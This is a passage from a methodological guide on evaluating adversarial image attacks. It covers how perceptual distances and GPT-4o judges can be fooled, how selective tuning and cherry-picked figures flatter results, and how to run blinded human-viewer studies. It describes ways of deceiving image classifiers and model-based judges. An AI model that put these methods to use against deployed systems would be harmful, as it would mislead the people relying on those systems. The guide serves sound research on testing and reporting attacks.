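The gap between LPA and PPGD points to a circularity in using a learned distance as a bound. Let $d^*$ be the difference that people see, $d$ the computed distance, and $e = d^* - d$ the amount by which the computation falls short. For an image inside the bound,

$$d^*(x, x') = d(x, x') + e(x, x') \leq \varepsilon + e(x, x')$$

An attack that needs more room to fool the classifier can find it wherever $e$ is large, in changes that people see but the distance underrates. The harder an attack searches, the more of these changes it is likely to find. LPA fooled a specially trained classifier 98.4% of the time at the bound of 0.5 and PPGD 68.6% of the time, so the stronger attack was also the more visible one. (PPGD may also have used less of the distance it was allowed, which would explain part of the gap.)

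A perceptual distance that usually agrees well with people can agree poorly with them on images optimised against it. If an attack uses LPIPS as a constraint, low LPIPS values mainly confirm that the attack obeyed that constraint. A measure the attack didn't use is better evidence, although networks trained on similar data may share some errors.

Learned distances are also easy to fool. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested DreamSim, a distance that combines three large image networks. Its makers tuned it on human judgements from NIGHTS, a collection of synthetic pictures that vary in pose, colour, the number of objects and other features. DreamSim matched people's judgements of which of two pictures was closer to a third 96.2% of the time. When the researchers altered the third picture by at most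 4/255, agreement fell to 0.5%.

In that experiment, a faint change produces a large distance. An attacker who wants to hide a visible change needs the opposite error, a small distance between images that look different. Croce and colleagues also produced this error by altering a plain grey image until its internal summary in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, nearly matched that of a chosen photograph. The result was only noise, but its CLIP-based distance from the photograph would be very small.

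### Distances that resist attack

Several teams have tried to fix this by training the distance to resist perturbations. Croce and colleagues altered CLIP's training so that its summary of a picture stays nearly the same under any change of up to 4/255, then tuned the network on NIGHTS. They compared it with two earlier robust distances, R-LPIPS and LipSim. The table shows agreement with people before and after an attack of 4/255.

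| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust CLIP is a large improvement and loses almost no accuracy on unattacked pictures. When the researchers repeated the grey-image experiment with it, they got a recognisable version of the photograph instead of noise.

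BAPPS is more relevant than NIGHTS for checking whether people notice a perturbation, because it contains human judgments about distortions such as noise and blur, while the judgments in NIGHTS are about what a picture shows. Under attack, robust CLIP agreed with people on BAPPS only 30.2% of the time, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

A network trained to ignore changes of up to 4/255 should give a small distance for such a change, but some people do see changes of that size. A robust distance may therefore be better suited to checking that a picture still shows the same thing than to checking that nobody can see the difference.

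### Automated scores and viewers' ratings

Unrestricted attacks are a harder case, because an image can change a great deal and still look real. Fazlija and colleagues compared automated scores with viewers' ratings of images from six such attacks. The viewers used a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real".

They first used measures that compare whole sets of images. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares the average and spread of the features that a network extracts from the real photographs with those from the altered ones. An attack called Natural Color Fool (NCF) scored best on this measure by a wide margin, although viewers found its images the least convincing. NCF recolours regions of a photograph, often in vivid and implausible colours. It also came first on a combined score from eight measures, while AdvPP, the attack that viewers found most convincing, came fifth.

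The number of images probably explains some of this, because the Fréchet distance tends to be larger for small sets. NCF fooled its target classifier with about 2,700 of the 2,966 photographs, while AdvPP did so with only about 240. The two attacks with the fewest images had the two largest distances. Two other measures in the combined score, recall and coverage, are higher when a set matches the variety of the real photographs, which has little to do with whether any one picture looks altered. The kernel distance is less sensitive to the size of the set. Its top two attacks were the two that viewers rated most real, but it still ranked NCF third.

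Scores for individual images did somewhat better, but still not well. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the images in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent, but its correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. No measure, including LPIPS, exceeded 0.27 for any of the other five attacks.

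Noise in the ratings partly explains the weak correlations. For four of the attacks, each image had fewer than four ratings on average, and no measure can correlate strongly with averages that unreliable. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation with their average ratings was still only 0.10.

TOPIQ and LPIPS compare a picture with its original, so they bear on whether a change is imperceptible, whereas the viewers rated each picture alone, which tests whether it looks realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.94 came from viewers who compared pairs and from averages over whole attacks, which helps explain why the figures here are lower.

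### GPT-4o as the viewer

A model that takes a single image and answers questions about it avoids this mismatch. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, much the same instructions as their human participants. It received one image at a time and rated it from −2 to +2. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave an altered image a negative rating, next to TOPIQ's rank correlation with the viewers.

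| Attack | GPT-4o flagged | TOPIQ correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 95% | 0.13 |
| cAdv | 90% | −0.06 |
| SemAdv | 89% | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | 0.27 |
| ACA | 61% | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | 29% | 0.10 |

GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real, but it did worst on AdvPP, where a reliable check was most needed. Its average rating for the AdvPP images was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while the human average was on the "modified" side. An author who looked only at GPT-4o's average would have concluded that the attack's images look real.

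GPT-4o's results look more useful when compared with its ratings of real photographs. It rated 29% of AdvPP's images negatively, but at most about 4% of the real photographs, which averaged +1.81. Judged by GPT-4o's answers, all six attacks would have failed a test of realism, as they did with the human viewers. AdvPP, ACA and SemAdv were the top three attacks for both GPT-4o and the viewers.

The main appeal of using a model instead of human viewers is its lower price. Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o cost about $4.90 at June 2025 prices, compared with roughly $293 for a study with human viewers.

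These figures may not hold for current models, which may detect far more, or different things. Anyone considering a newer model as a judge can test it on the same pictures, which Fazlija and colleagues published with more than 34,000 human ratings. The test should include AdvPP, because detecting only NCF's garish colours is weak evidence that a model can replace human viewers.

A better model may not be a safe judge either. Zhao and colleagues' attack, which often misled GPT-6 Astra, aimed to change what a model identifies in a picture, not whether it classifies the picture as altered. An attacker who knew which model would be the judge could target that classification too.

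### Screening and tuning

Automated checks are most useful for rejecting attacks early. If a model flags an attack's images far more often than it flags real photographs, the researcher can improve the attack before paying people to look at the images. Checks with GPT-4o, at about $5 each, could have revealed this problem for all six attacks. A good score is weaker evidence, because the check may have missed what people would see.

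A researcher can also use a perceptual distance to tune one attack, for instance to find which of several step sizes changes the image least at the same success rate. This is safer than using it to compare different kinds of attack, because the distance's errors are more likely to differ between kinds of attack than between settings of the same one. The distance used for tuning should not be the one the attack itself uses.

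Tuning, however, brings back a milder form of the circularity. If a researcher tries fifty settings and keeps the one that scores best, its lead may come partly from errors in the measure. In that case the score is too favourable, and running the same measure on new images will not reveal the problem. Viewers can reveal it if they see images made with the final settings. Sharif and colleagues recommend using human studies alongside the known measures until somebody finds a better measure.

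## Choosing attack settings by eye, and reporting the choice

*Attack settings*, or hyperparameters, are the values a researcher fixes before running an attack, including $\varepsilon$, the number of steps and the weight given to one part of the loss. Researchers often choose them by running the attack, looking at the images and adjusting the settings until the images seem acceptable. This is a sensible way to find good settings, but it is weak evidence that the images look real, and some papers offer no other evidence.

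### Why researchers tune by looking

Many attacks have no norm bound to set. Carlini and Wagner's best-known attack, for example, searches for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x, x') + c\,\tilde{L}(x')$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the original, and $\tilde{L}$ is a number that falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer the attacker wants. A larger weight $c$ makes the attack succeed more often but changes the picture more. The formula doesn't determine how much change is too much, so somebody has to decide.

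Newer attacks have more of these settings. Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks. For one of them, DiffAttack, they used weights of 10, 10,000 and 100 on three parts of the loss and started the attack at step 15 of a 20-step image-generation process. Nobody could guess from these values how visible the changes to the image would be.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) say that choosing attack settings usually means trading off how well the attack works against how visible it is. They found that the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms did not reflect how visible the changes to their signs were, so they also judged the signs by eye. No single set of values worked best for every sign, so they had more images to inspect.

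Researchers also choose $\varepsilon$ by eye for norm-bounded attacks. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, complain that authors often pick the size of an attack arbitrarily and justify the choice by "qualitative inspection". This makes it hard to compare results across models, datasets and norms.

### How four teams chose their settings

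Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018), in *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, trained networks to resist four attacks in turn. They chose their attack settings through "a trade-off between attack rates and visual inspecting" the altered images. They list the chosen values, but not the range they searched, how many images were inspected or who inspected them.

They add that they checked some of the images to make sure they were "not just noise". This is a much weaker standard than the one in their introduction, where they describe adversarial examples as indistinguishable from clean ones. For CIFAR-10, they chose a bound of 0.3 for the single-step attack on a known model, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. A picture of a horse altered that much may still be recognisable, but almost anyone would see the noise.

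The settings also had a large effect on the results. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD, and the attack still caused errors on 25.1% of photographs of house numbers. When they doubled both $\varepsilon$ and the number of steps, it caused errors on 98.1%. Which figure matters depends on whether the images made at the doubled settings still looked acceptable, which can't be judged from images made at the lower settings.

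Sharif and colleagues also chose a value by trial, an $L_2$ distance of 6, but then tested it in their label study. The people who labelled the images had not helped choose the value, so their answers could have shown that it was a poor choice.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, chose attack settings by a written rule instead of by eye, so anyone can repeat their search and get the same answer. For each attack, they chose the setting that fooled their model most often among those with an average SSIM of at least 0.4. For most of the attacks that use a model's answers or gradients, they searched every $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.3 in steps of 0.01.

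But Alecci and colleagues give no evidence from viewers for the threshold of 0.4, which is loose. It allows noise of about 9/255 on a flat sky, by the SSIM formula given earlier. It allows every $\varepsilon$ they tried, including 0.3, on the busy texture from the same example. The limit also applies only to the average, so half of the pictures could score 0.8 and the other half 0.

Duhme and colleagues also follow a written rule, but theirs sets how far the attack must lower accuracy, without limiting how the images look. They choose the $\varepsilon$ that cuts a model's accuracy to one third of its ordinary level, for example from 90% to 30%. They say they value consistency over good-looking images. The rule suits their comparison of norms, but a more robust model needs a larger $\varepsilon$ to reach the target, so its images will usually look worse.

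### The researcher as viewer

The person who tunes an attack is more likely than a stranger to notice the perturbation. They know which images are altered, what the perturbation looks like and where it tends to appear, and they can switch between the altered image and the original.

However, the researcher also knows what every picture shows, so they may see a horse where a stranger would see a brown blur. After an afternoon of looking at the same noise, they may stop noticing it. They probably also want the attack to work. These influences can bias their judgement in different directions, so only asking strangers can show how far it is from a stranger's.

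Using the same images for tuning and display can also mislead readers. Suppose a researcher adjusts a weight until ten photographs look good. If most of them show leaves and gravel, which hide noise well, the same weight may leave obvious speckle in a photograph of the sky. If the paper prints only those ten photographs, readers can't see how the attack looks on images it wasn't tuned for.

### How trying many settings flatters the best one

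Suppose that viewers truly notice 70% of alterations under each of 20 settings, so that no setting is better than any other. A researcher tries each setting on 10 images and counts how many alterations the viewers notice. The most likely count is seven, but luck will make some counts lower. For a single setting, the chance of five or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{10-k} \approx 0.150$$

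The chance that at least one of the 20 settings gives five or fewer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.150)^{20} \approx 0.96$$

The researcher will therefore almost certainly find a setting under which viewers noticed no more than half of the alterations. The effect grows with the number of settings:

| Settings tried | Chance that at least one shows 5 or fewer detections | Average of the lowest count |
|---|---|---|
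| 1 | 15% | 7.0 |
| 5 | 56% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 80% | 4.7 |
| 20 | 96% | 4.2 |

A researcher who tries 20 settings and reports only the best one will, on average, report that viewers noticed 42% of the alterations. Every count is accurate, but the figure is misleading because readers don't know about the other 19 settings.

This calculation assumes that the results for different settings are independent. If the researcher uses the same ten images each time, the counts will tend to rise and fall together, and the lowest will be less extreme. But if changes happen to be hard to see in those ten images, every setting will seem better than it is, and comparing the settings won't reveal this. Real settings also differ in how visible their changes are, so the best-scoring setting is often better than average, though its score will still tend to be too good.

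Using more images reduces the problem. With 100 images per setting, the chance that viewers notice half or fewer of the alterations under even one of the 20 settings is less than one in 2,000. Tuning on a few images and then testing only the chosen setting on 100 new ones usually takes less work. Viewers will notice about 70 of the alterations in the new images, give or take five.

Psychologists have studied the same problem in data analysis. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated researchers who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, control for gender or drop a condition. With all four options available, the simulated researchers found a "significant" effect in 61% of experiments where none existed, instead of the expected 5%. Each choice was easy to defend on its own, and readers would have seen only the analysis that gave a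 significant result.

### Reporting the amount of tuning

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, examined how much tuning affects comparisons between language-processing models. In classifying the sentiment of sentences, a simple statistical method did better than a neural network when each had fewer than 10 tuning trials, but the network did better with more. They recommend reporting the best result a researcher should expect after each number of trials, much like the last column of the table above. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) examines their method of estimating these expected results, and likewise treats underreported tuning as a problem with real consequences.

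A comparison of adversarial images is unfair if the authors tune their own attack over 50 settings but run the older attacks at default values. The new attack may look less visible only because of the extra tuning.

Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 14% described the search for them, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range searched. The survey is old and covers a different field, but the paper by Vijaykeerthy and colleagues does the same, listing the chosen values and leaving out the search. Dodge and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible method, because different people make different decisions.

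NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, made authors fill in a reproducibility checklist for their 2019 submissions. Later versions include a question about how authors chose their hyperparameters. An author could truthfully answer "by visual inspection", but that answer would give readers nothing to check.

### Why printed examples look better than the rest

Fazlija and colleagues generated thousands of images with published attacks and compared them with the examples in the original papers. The vivid colours from NCF and the distinctive patches of colour from cAdv, both recolouring attacks, also appeared in the published examples but were "less pronounced" there.

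Fazlija and colleagues offer two explanations. The original authors may have chosen their examples strategically. Or the attacks may have had to make larger changes because the researchers used them against a network trained to resist perturbations, while earlier papers had attacked ordinary ones. Different settings are an unlikely cause, since the researchers took the attack settings from the original papers. Someone could distinguish between the two explanations by running the attacks on an ordinary network and drawing images at random. If those images looked as mild as the published ones, the robust network would be the better explanation.

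Choosing which examples to show can make almost any attack look good. If viewers notice 70% of an attack's images, they miss 300 out of every 1,000, and an author needs only six of those to fill a figure. If the author drew six images at random instead, viewers would miss all six in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such draws.

A figure can also be unrepresentative even if nobody meant to make the attack look better. To compare all six attacks side by side, Fazlija and colleagues show a photograph on which each one succeeded. This keeps the subject the same across the images, but AdvPP succeeded on only about 8% of the photographs, so the example has to come from that small and possibly unusual group.

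### A procedure for tuning by eye

Researchers can keep tuning by eye if they test the chosen settings separately:

1. **Write down the criterion before tuning.** It should say which claim the images have to meet and how to weigh appearance against success. For example: "Choose the setting that fools the model most often, as long as people flag altered images at most 10 percentage points more often than originals."
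2. **Set the test images aside.** Draw the tuning and test images at random from the same collection, and do not use any photograph in both.
3. **Log every setting tried**, including those abandoned after one look. For each, record the values, the images, the success rate, who looked, on what screen, for how long and what they answered.
4. **Hide the answers from whoever is looking.** A short script can mix altered and unaltered pictures in random order.
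5. **Freeze the values.** Save them with a date and the version of the code before running the attack on any test image.
6. **Test on new images**, with viewers who had no part in the tuning.

The researchers can judge the images themselves in steps 3 and 4, because their answers serve only to pick a setting. Colleagues from another project would be better. Salamati and colleagues asked 20 people who did not know the purpose of the experiment to pick the altered images closest to an original.

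If the test goes badly, the researcher can tune again, but will need new test images and should report both attempts. Reusing the old test images would make them tuning images and reintroduce the selection effect.

The best settings sometimes differ from image to image, as Morgulis and colleagues found with their signs. The researcher should then freeze the rule that picks the settings and count every attempt. If the rule tries 30 settings on each photograph and keeps the best-looking success, all 30 tries are part of the attack.

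One setting may also suit some classes of pictures better than others. When Alecci and colleagues trained a model on unequal numbers of pictures from two classes, the class with more pictures tended to need larger perturbations. They advise attackers who care about image quality to tune the setting for each class separately.

### What to print

Readers need to see how success and visibility change across the whole range of settings searched, because which attack looks most real can depend on the setting. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports how often people preferred an altered image, where a perfect attack would score 0.5. An ordinary repeated-step attack scored 0.497, ahead of the paper's own colour attack (0.476) and texture attack (0.433). With larger perturbations, the ordinary attack fell to 0.332, behind the colour attack at 0.437 and the texture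 attack at 0.406.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran each attack at three bounds and plotted how often it fooled the model against how often viewers spotted the change. Readers can then decide how much visibility to accept and see which attack is strongest at that level.

Authors should measure success and visibility on the same images. Suppose that an attack fools the model with 80% of its images and viewers miss the change in 30%. The share that does both could be anywhere from

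$$0.8 + 0.3 - 1 = 0.1$$

to 0.3. It will be near the bottom of that range if the images that people miss are mostly the ones that fail to fool the model, which is likely when a small change is both harder to see and less effective.

The paper should also report the size of the perturbations in the usual norms and in at least one perceptual distance that the attack did not use. Other researchers can use these numbers to check whether they have reproduced the attack, though the numbers do not show that the images look real.

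Authors should use a random-number generator to pick the examples in their figures from all of the attack's test images. A second set can show the images that viewers noticed most often, and a third can show the images that failed to fool the model. Authors should also publish the full-size files, because a picture printed three centimetres wide hides a lot of noise.

### A model statement

Here is how a paper might report the choice of settings. The attack and all of the numbers are invented.

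> We wanted people who saw an altered image without the original to take it for an unmodified photograph. Before tuning, we decided to use the loss weight that fooled the network most often, provided that people flagged altered images at most 10 percentage points more often than originals. We tried eight weights (0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) with 100 steps, each on the same 60 randomly drawn ImageNet photographs. We also tried two weights with 50 steps and dropped them because the attack rarely succeeded. Two authors and one colleague from outside the project judged the images on laptops, with no time limit. We mixed in unaltered photographs without telling the judges which were which. At a weight of 4, the attack fooled the network on 47 of the 60 photographs, and the judges flagged 19% of the altered images and 12% of the originals. At a weight of 8, it fooled the network on 54, but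 they flagged 31% of the altered images. The appendix gives the results for all ten settings. We fixed the weight at 4 and ran the attack on 500 new photographs. It fooled the network on 370 (74%). Among these, the median perturbation was 14 in $L_2$ and 0.21 in $L_\infty$, and the median LPIPS distance was 0.08 (AlexNet, learned weights). Viewers who had no part in the tuning flagged 24% of the images that fooled the network and 11% of the originals, a gap of 13 points, which exceeds our limit of 10. We used a random-number generator to choose the 12 examples in the main figure from all 500 images. The appendix shows the 12 that viewers flagged most often and 12 that failed to fool the network.

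The invented attack does not meet its target, because the gap between altered and original images grows from 7 points in tuning to 13 in the test. An author who stopped after tuning would have reported a success. Readers can still use the result, for instance to compare this attack with another or to try a weight of 2.

### One convincing image or a rate

How much of this an author needs to do depends on the claim. Some claims need only one convincing image. For example, to show that a norm bound permits an image that people misread, a researcher can search for as long as they like, edit pictures by hand and discard any failures. Sharif and colleagues made this kind of claim about the common bounds.

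An author making such a claim still has to check the chosen image on new people. Suppose that each of 100 altered images would be noticed by 70% of people, and that three viewers look at each one. The chance that all three miss the change in a given image is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

Two or three of the 100 images will therefore probably look perfect by luck. If the author picks one of these and shows it to 30 new people, about 21 of them will notice the change.

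Claims that an attack "produces realistic images", that people rarely notice its changes, or that it is less visible than another attack are all claims about rates. Hand-picked examples can't support them. The author needs to take a random sample of the attack's images, made with fixed settings, and say which images the rate covers.

Morgulis and colleagues report both that altered speed-limit signs can fool a real car's sign-reading system and how often they do. They made about 1,500 altered signs, kept roughly 100 that did well against a second classifier, and chose by hand which of those to print. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's system. A single sign that fooled it consistently is enough to support the first claim, but the 40% applies only to signs that survived the selection. The rate for all 1,500 would almost certainly be lower.

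## Designing a study with independent viewers

After a researcher fixes an attack's settings, independent viewers have to look at the images. These are people who did not make the images or choose the settings, and who do not know which images are altered. Anyone who sits with them should not know either, because a pause or a glance can reveal the answer. Online studies mostly avoid this problem because a program shows the images in random order.

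### Who should look

Television engineers have had rules for such studies since 1974. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that sets technical standards, publishes the current version, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). The rules exclude viewers who know a system in detail because they helped develop it. The members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team who labelled their own altered pictures would not qualify, though a colleague from an unrelated project might.

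ITU allows both expert viewers, who know the faults that a system tends to produce, and non-experts. The right group for a study of adversarial images depends on who would see the images in use. A study of chest X-rays needs radiologists, because most people don't know what a normal X-ray looks like and can't say whether an altered one looks odd. Ordinary people are the right judges of holiday photographs. If an author claims that nobody can see the change, the viewers should include people who examine edited photographs for a living.

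Sometimes the right judges are the people whose pictures the attack alters. Some tools make small changes to photographs or artworks to stop image generators from copying them, and the owner has to decide whether to publish the altered version. An illustrator may object to a faint texture that strangers would never notice, or may see it clearly and accept it in exchange for protection. Researchers should therefore ask owners whether the change bothers them as well as whether they can see it. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) includes a scale for this, which Fora Soft, a video software company, describes as running from "imperceptible" through "perceptible, but not annoying" to "very annoying". Owners may be lenient because they want the protection to work, so their answers can't replace those of strangers.

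### What to ask them

Each of the four claims about how an image looks needs its own task.

| Task | What it tests | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether two pictures are the same or different | Imperceptible | Answers for identical pairs |
| Pick which of two copies differs from a marked original | Imperceptible | The 50% expected from guessing |
| Rate one picture as real or modified | Realistic | Ratings of unaltered photographs |
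| Name the object | Label-preserving | Names that other people give the originals |
| Increase a change until it shows | The just-noticeable difference | Trials in which nothing changes at first |
| Do a job in which the images turn up | Unsuspicious in its setting | Reports about unaltered images |

Researchers often show viewers an altered picture beside its original and ask which one is altered. Viewers can answer wrongly even when the change is visible. If a beige bedroom wall has been turned green, for example, they can see that the pictures differ but not which colour the wall really is. They would be right about half the time, and the researchers might conclude that they couldn't see the change. Researchers can avoid this mistake by marking the original or by asking only whether the pictures differ.

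Rating one picture at a time has the opposite limitation. According to Fora Soft, the same ITU recommendation warns that people who rate a video clip alone may miss faults they would easily see beside the original, such as slightly duller colours. A good score for images rated alone therefore supports the claim that they look realistic, but not that the changes to them are imperceptible.

A study can have viewers adjust the noise in an image until they can see it, but this method is hard to apply to an attack that redraws part of a picture. It also doesn't show whether the images the attack produces would pass as real.

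To test whether an image arouses suspicion, a study has to give viewers a task that resembles the setting where people would encounter the image. For instance, viewers could sort street photographs for a map, and the researcher could count how many viewers report the stop sign with stickers on it. Mentioning altered signs beforehand would spoil the test.

### How the answer options changed a result

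When people choose from a list of labels, the other labels on the list can affect the result more than the wording of the question. A dispute about "fooling images" shows how. These are computer-generated patterns that look like nothing in particular to most people, but a network classifies them as objects with high confidence. Unlike ordinary adversarial images, they have no originals, but the same difficulty arises whenever a study offers people labels.

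In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine had labeled each of 48 adversarial images and asked them to guess the label. Given the machine's label and one taken at random from another image, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

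Psychologists at the University of Bristol reanalysed these results in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and objected to the way Zhou and Firestone had counted agreement. Someone who guesses will match the machine on one of the 48 patterns on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. If $K$ is the number of matches, the share of blindfolded people who would count as agreeing is

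$$P(K \geq 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(K = 1) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45$$

The average person in that experiment matched the machine on 4.86 of the 48 patterns, or 10.1%. That is nearly five times what guessing would produce, so people had some idea of the machine's answers, but far less than one would expect from the 88% figure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on even half of the patterns.

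The Bristol researchers then varied the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. They showed people ten of the patterns, each with four labels. One group of 100 people saw the machine's label with three random ones and chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people saw it with three labels that suited the pattern's visible features. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

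Rewording the question made almost no difference. When Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" instead of asking people to guess the machine's answer, average agreement on the 48-label task was 10.0% rather than 10.1%.

Zhou and Firestone had also worried that random labels were too easy to rule out. In one experiment, they had people choose between the network's top two labels, such as bagel and pretzel for a golden blob, and 91% of people still chose the first label most of the time. The Bristol researchers reply that the network usually gave its first label more than 99% confidence, so its second may not be the most tempting alternative for people. But the Bristol researchers chose their own alternatives by eye to share features with each pattern, which was bound to make the network's label harder to pick.

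The two results are compatible because people can rule out labels that plainly don't fit a pattern, but can rarely pick the machine's label from several that do. Neither result shows that someone who saw the orange curve without labels would think of a volcano, and Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could easily name such objects unprompted.

Agreement also depended on which patterns people saw. The Bristol researchers had five patterns for each object and asked other people which looked most and least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the patterns judged most similar and below chance for those judged least similar.

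A test of whether an altered image keeps its label overstates the attack's success if viewers choose from a list where the wrong answers are easy to rule out. Most people will call a badly smeared picture of a horse a horse if the only other option is "teapot". The list should include the model's wrong answer, some objects that a confused viewer might see, and "I can't tell". If viewers type their own answers instead, someone who doesn't know which images are altered should decide whether answers like "pony" count as "horse".

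### How the images should appear

A short viewing time helps the attack by making the images harder to tell apart. Brief exposure suits a claim about drivers who glance at a road sign, but a claim that people can't tell the images apart needs unlimited time. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), a test of whether computer-generated pictures look real, measured how long people need. The program first showed each picture for half a second, then a burst of scrambled patterns. It shortened the next exposure by 30 milliseconds when the viewer kept answering correctly and lengthened it by 10 milliseconds after a mistake. For the most convincing set of faces, people needed 439 milliseconds on average, so a study that flashed those faces for 200 milliseconds would have made them seem more realistic than they were.

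Attacks are also harder to spot in small pictures, which leave out details that might give them away. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people with no time limit misjudged half of the pictures when the faces were 64 pixels across, but only 27.6% when they were 1,024 pixels across. The same type of generator made both sets of faces, but it was trained on different photographs for each set, so size may not explain the whole difference.

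Viewing distance matters for the same reason. ITU's standard distance is the one at which a pixel takes up one sixtieth of a degree of the viewer's sight, roughly the finest detail that normal eyes can make out. For pixels of width $w$, that distance is

$$\frac{w}{\tan(1/60^\circ)} \approx 3{,}438\,w$$

On a desktop screen with pixels 0.25 millimetres wide, this viewing distance is 86 centimetres. A researcher can fix the chair in place in a laboratory, but online can only ask people to sit at arm's length and record the size of their screens.

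The web page can also change the perturbation. If a browser shrinks a picture to half its width, it typically blends each block of four pixels into one, which cuts random noise of 8 steps to about 4. Saving the file as a JPEG can remove some of the noise too. Researchers should use a lossless format such as PNG and show the picture at full size. The ITU advises laboratories to switch off any image enhancement on consumer screens.

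Unless the claim is about comparison, nobody should see both versions of a photograph. Random selection doesn't guarantee this. In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues' framework, the program draws 50 real photographs for each person from a set of 2,966 and independently draws 50 altered ones made from the same set. The expected number of photographs that a person sees in both forms is

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{2{,}966} \approx 0.84$$

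and more than half of the participants will see at least one. One repeated photograph among 100 pictures will barely affect the averages, but a line of code could prevent it.

Most studies make half of the pictures real, so their results are equally precise for real and altered pictures. Zhou and colleagues tell viewers about the even split, because workers on Mechanical Turk discuss tasks in forums and some would find out anyway. But a viewer who has already called 50 pictures fake may call the rest real to match the split. SCOOTER's instructions do not mention the split.

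The ITU limits a session to half an hour and starts it with about five practice pictures, whose scores the researcher discards. It also says that the test should include difficult pictures, because results on easy ones don't predict how a system will handle hard ones. For an attack that adds noise, photographs of clear skies would work well. The researcher should report results for the difficult pictures separately from those for the random sample.

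### The SCOOTER protocol

Fazlija and colleagues publish SCOOTER's software and instructions for others to use. A study goes as follows:

1. People sign up through Prolific, on a laptop or desktop computer. Prolific lets in only those who have said that they are fluent in English and not colour-blind. The page asks them to turn their screen brightness to 100% and switch off any blue-light filter.
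2. They take a colour-vision test of five dotted pictures, four with a hidden digit and one without. A single wrong answer ends the study for them.
3. They read an explanation of common edits, with examples, and a warning that the real photographs are old and sometimes badly lit. They then see six pairs of pictures and have to find the edited one in at least five.
4. They rate 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are real, 50 are altered and six are attention checks. Three of the checks are badly damaged photographs, which people should rate as modified, and the other three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more is left out of the results.
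5. Everyone receives some payment. The rate is £9 an hour, or £2.70 for the expected 18 minutes. People who fail the colour test receive £0.10, those who fail the practice pairs £0.90, and those who fail the attention checks £1.73.

Fazlija and colleagues made the practice pictures in an ordinary photo editor instead of using an attack, so that viewers wouldn't learn what any particular attack looks like. Someone who guessed would have a 7/64 chance, or about 11%, of finding the edited picture in at least five of the six pairs. The practice pairs therefore screen out most careless people, and the attention checks may catch the rest.

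Prolific can screen participants without announcing the requirements. Fazlija and colleagues value this because people who know the requirements may lie to get in, but they undermine it by stating in their template for the public advertisement that participants must be fluent in English and must not be colour-blind.

The checks remove many people. For the first experiment, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people and could use the answers from 74. Sixteen dropped out early, never started or had technical problems, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the practice pairs and 5 failed the attention checks. At that rate, a researcher who needs 50 complete responses would have to invite nearly 90 people. All 17 who failed the colour test had told Prolific that they were not colour-blind. Some may have been careless, since many people across the six experiments failed to choose "I don't see a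 digit" for the picture without one.

Fazlija and colleagues also suggest some optional filters, but the cut-offs come from experiments in which viewers usually spotted the alterations, so the filters could bias a study of a better attack. One removes people who give the same answer 11 or more times in a row, which an honest viewer might well do if every picture looked real. Another removes people whose ratings of altered images have a standard deviation above about 1.81. A confident viewer who was fooled half the time would answer +2 and −2 equally often, giving a standard deviation of 2, and would be removed. The attention checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on how convincing the attack is.

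### HYPE and the ITU rules

SCOOTER resembles the untimed version of HYPE, which also shows people 50 real pictures and 50 others. The ITU's rules cover a wider range of tests and are written for tests run in a laboratory.

| | SCOOTER | HYPE, untimed | ITU television tests |
|---|---|---|---|
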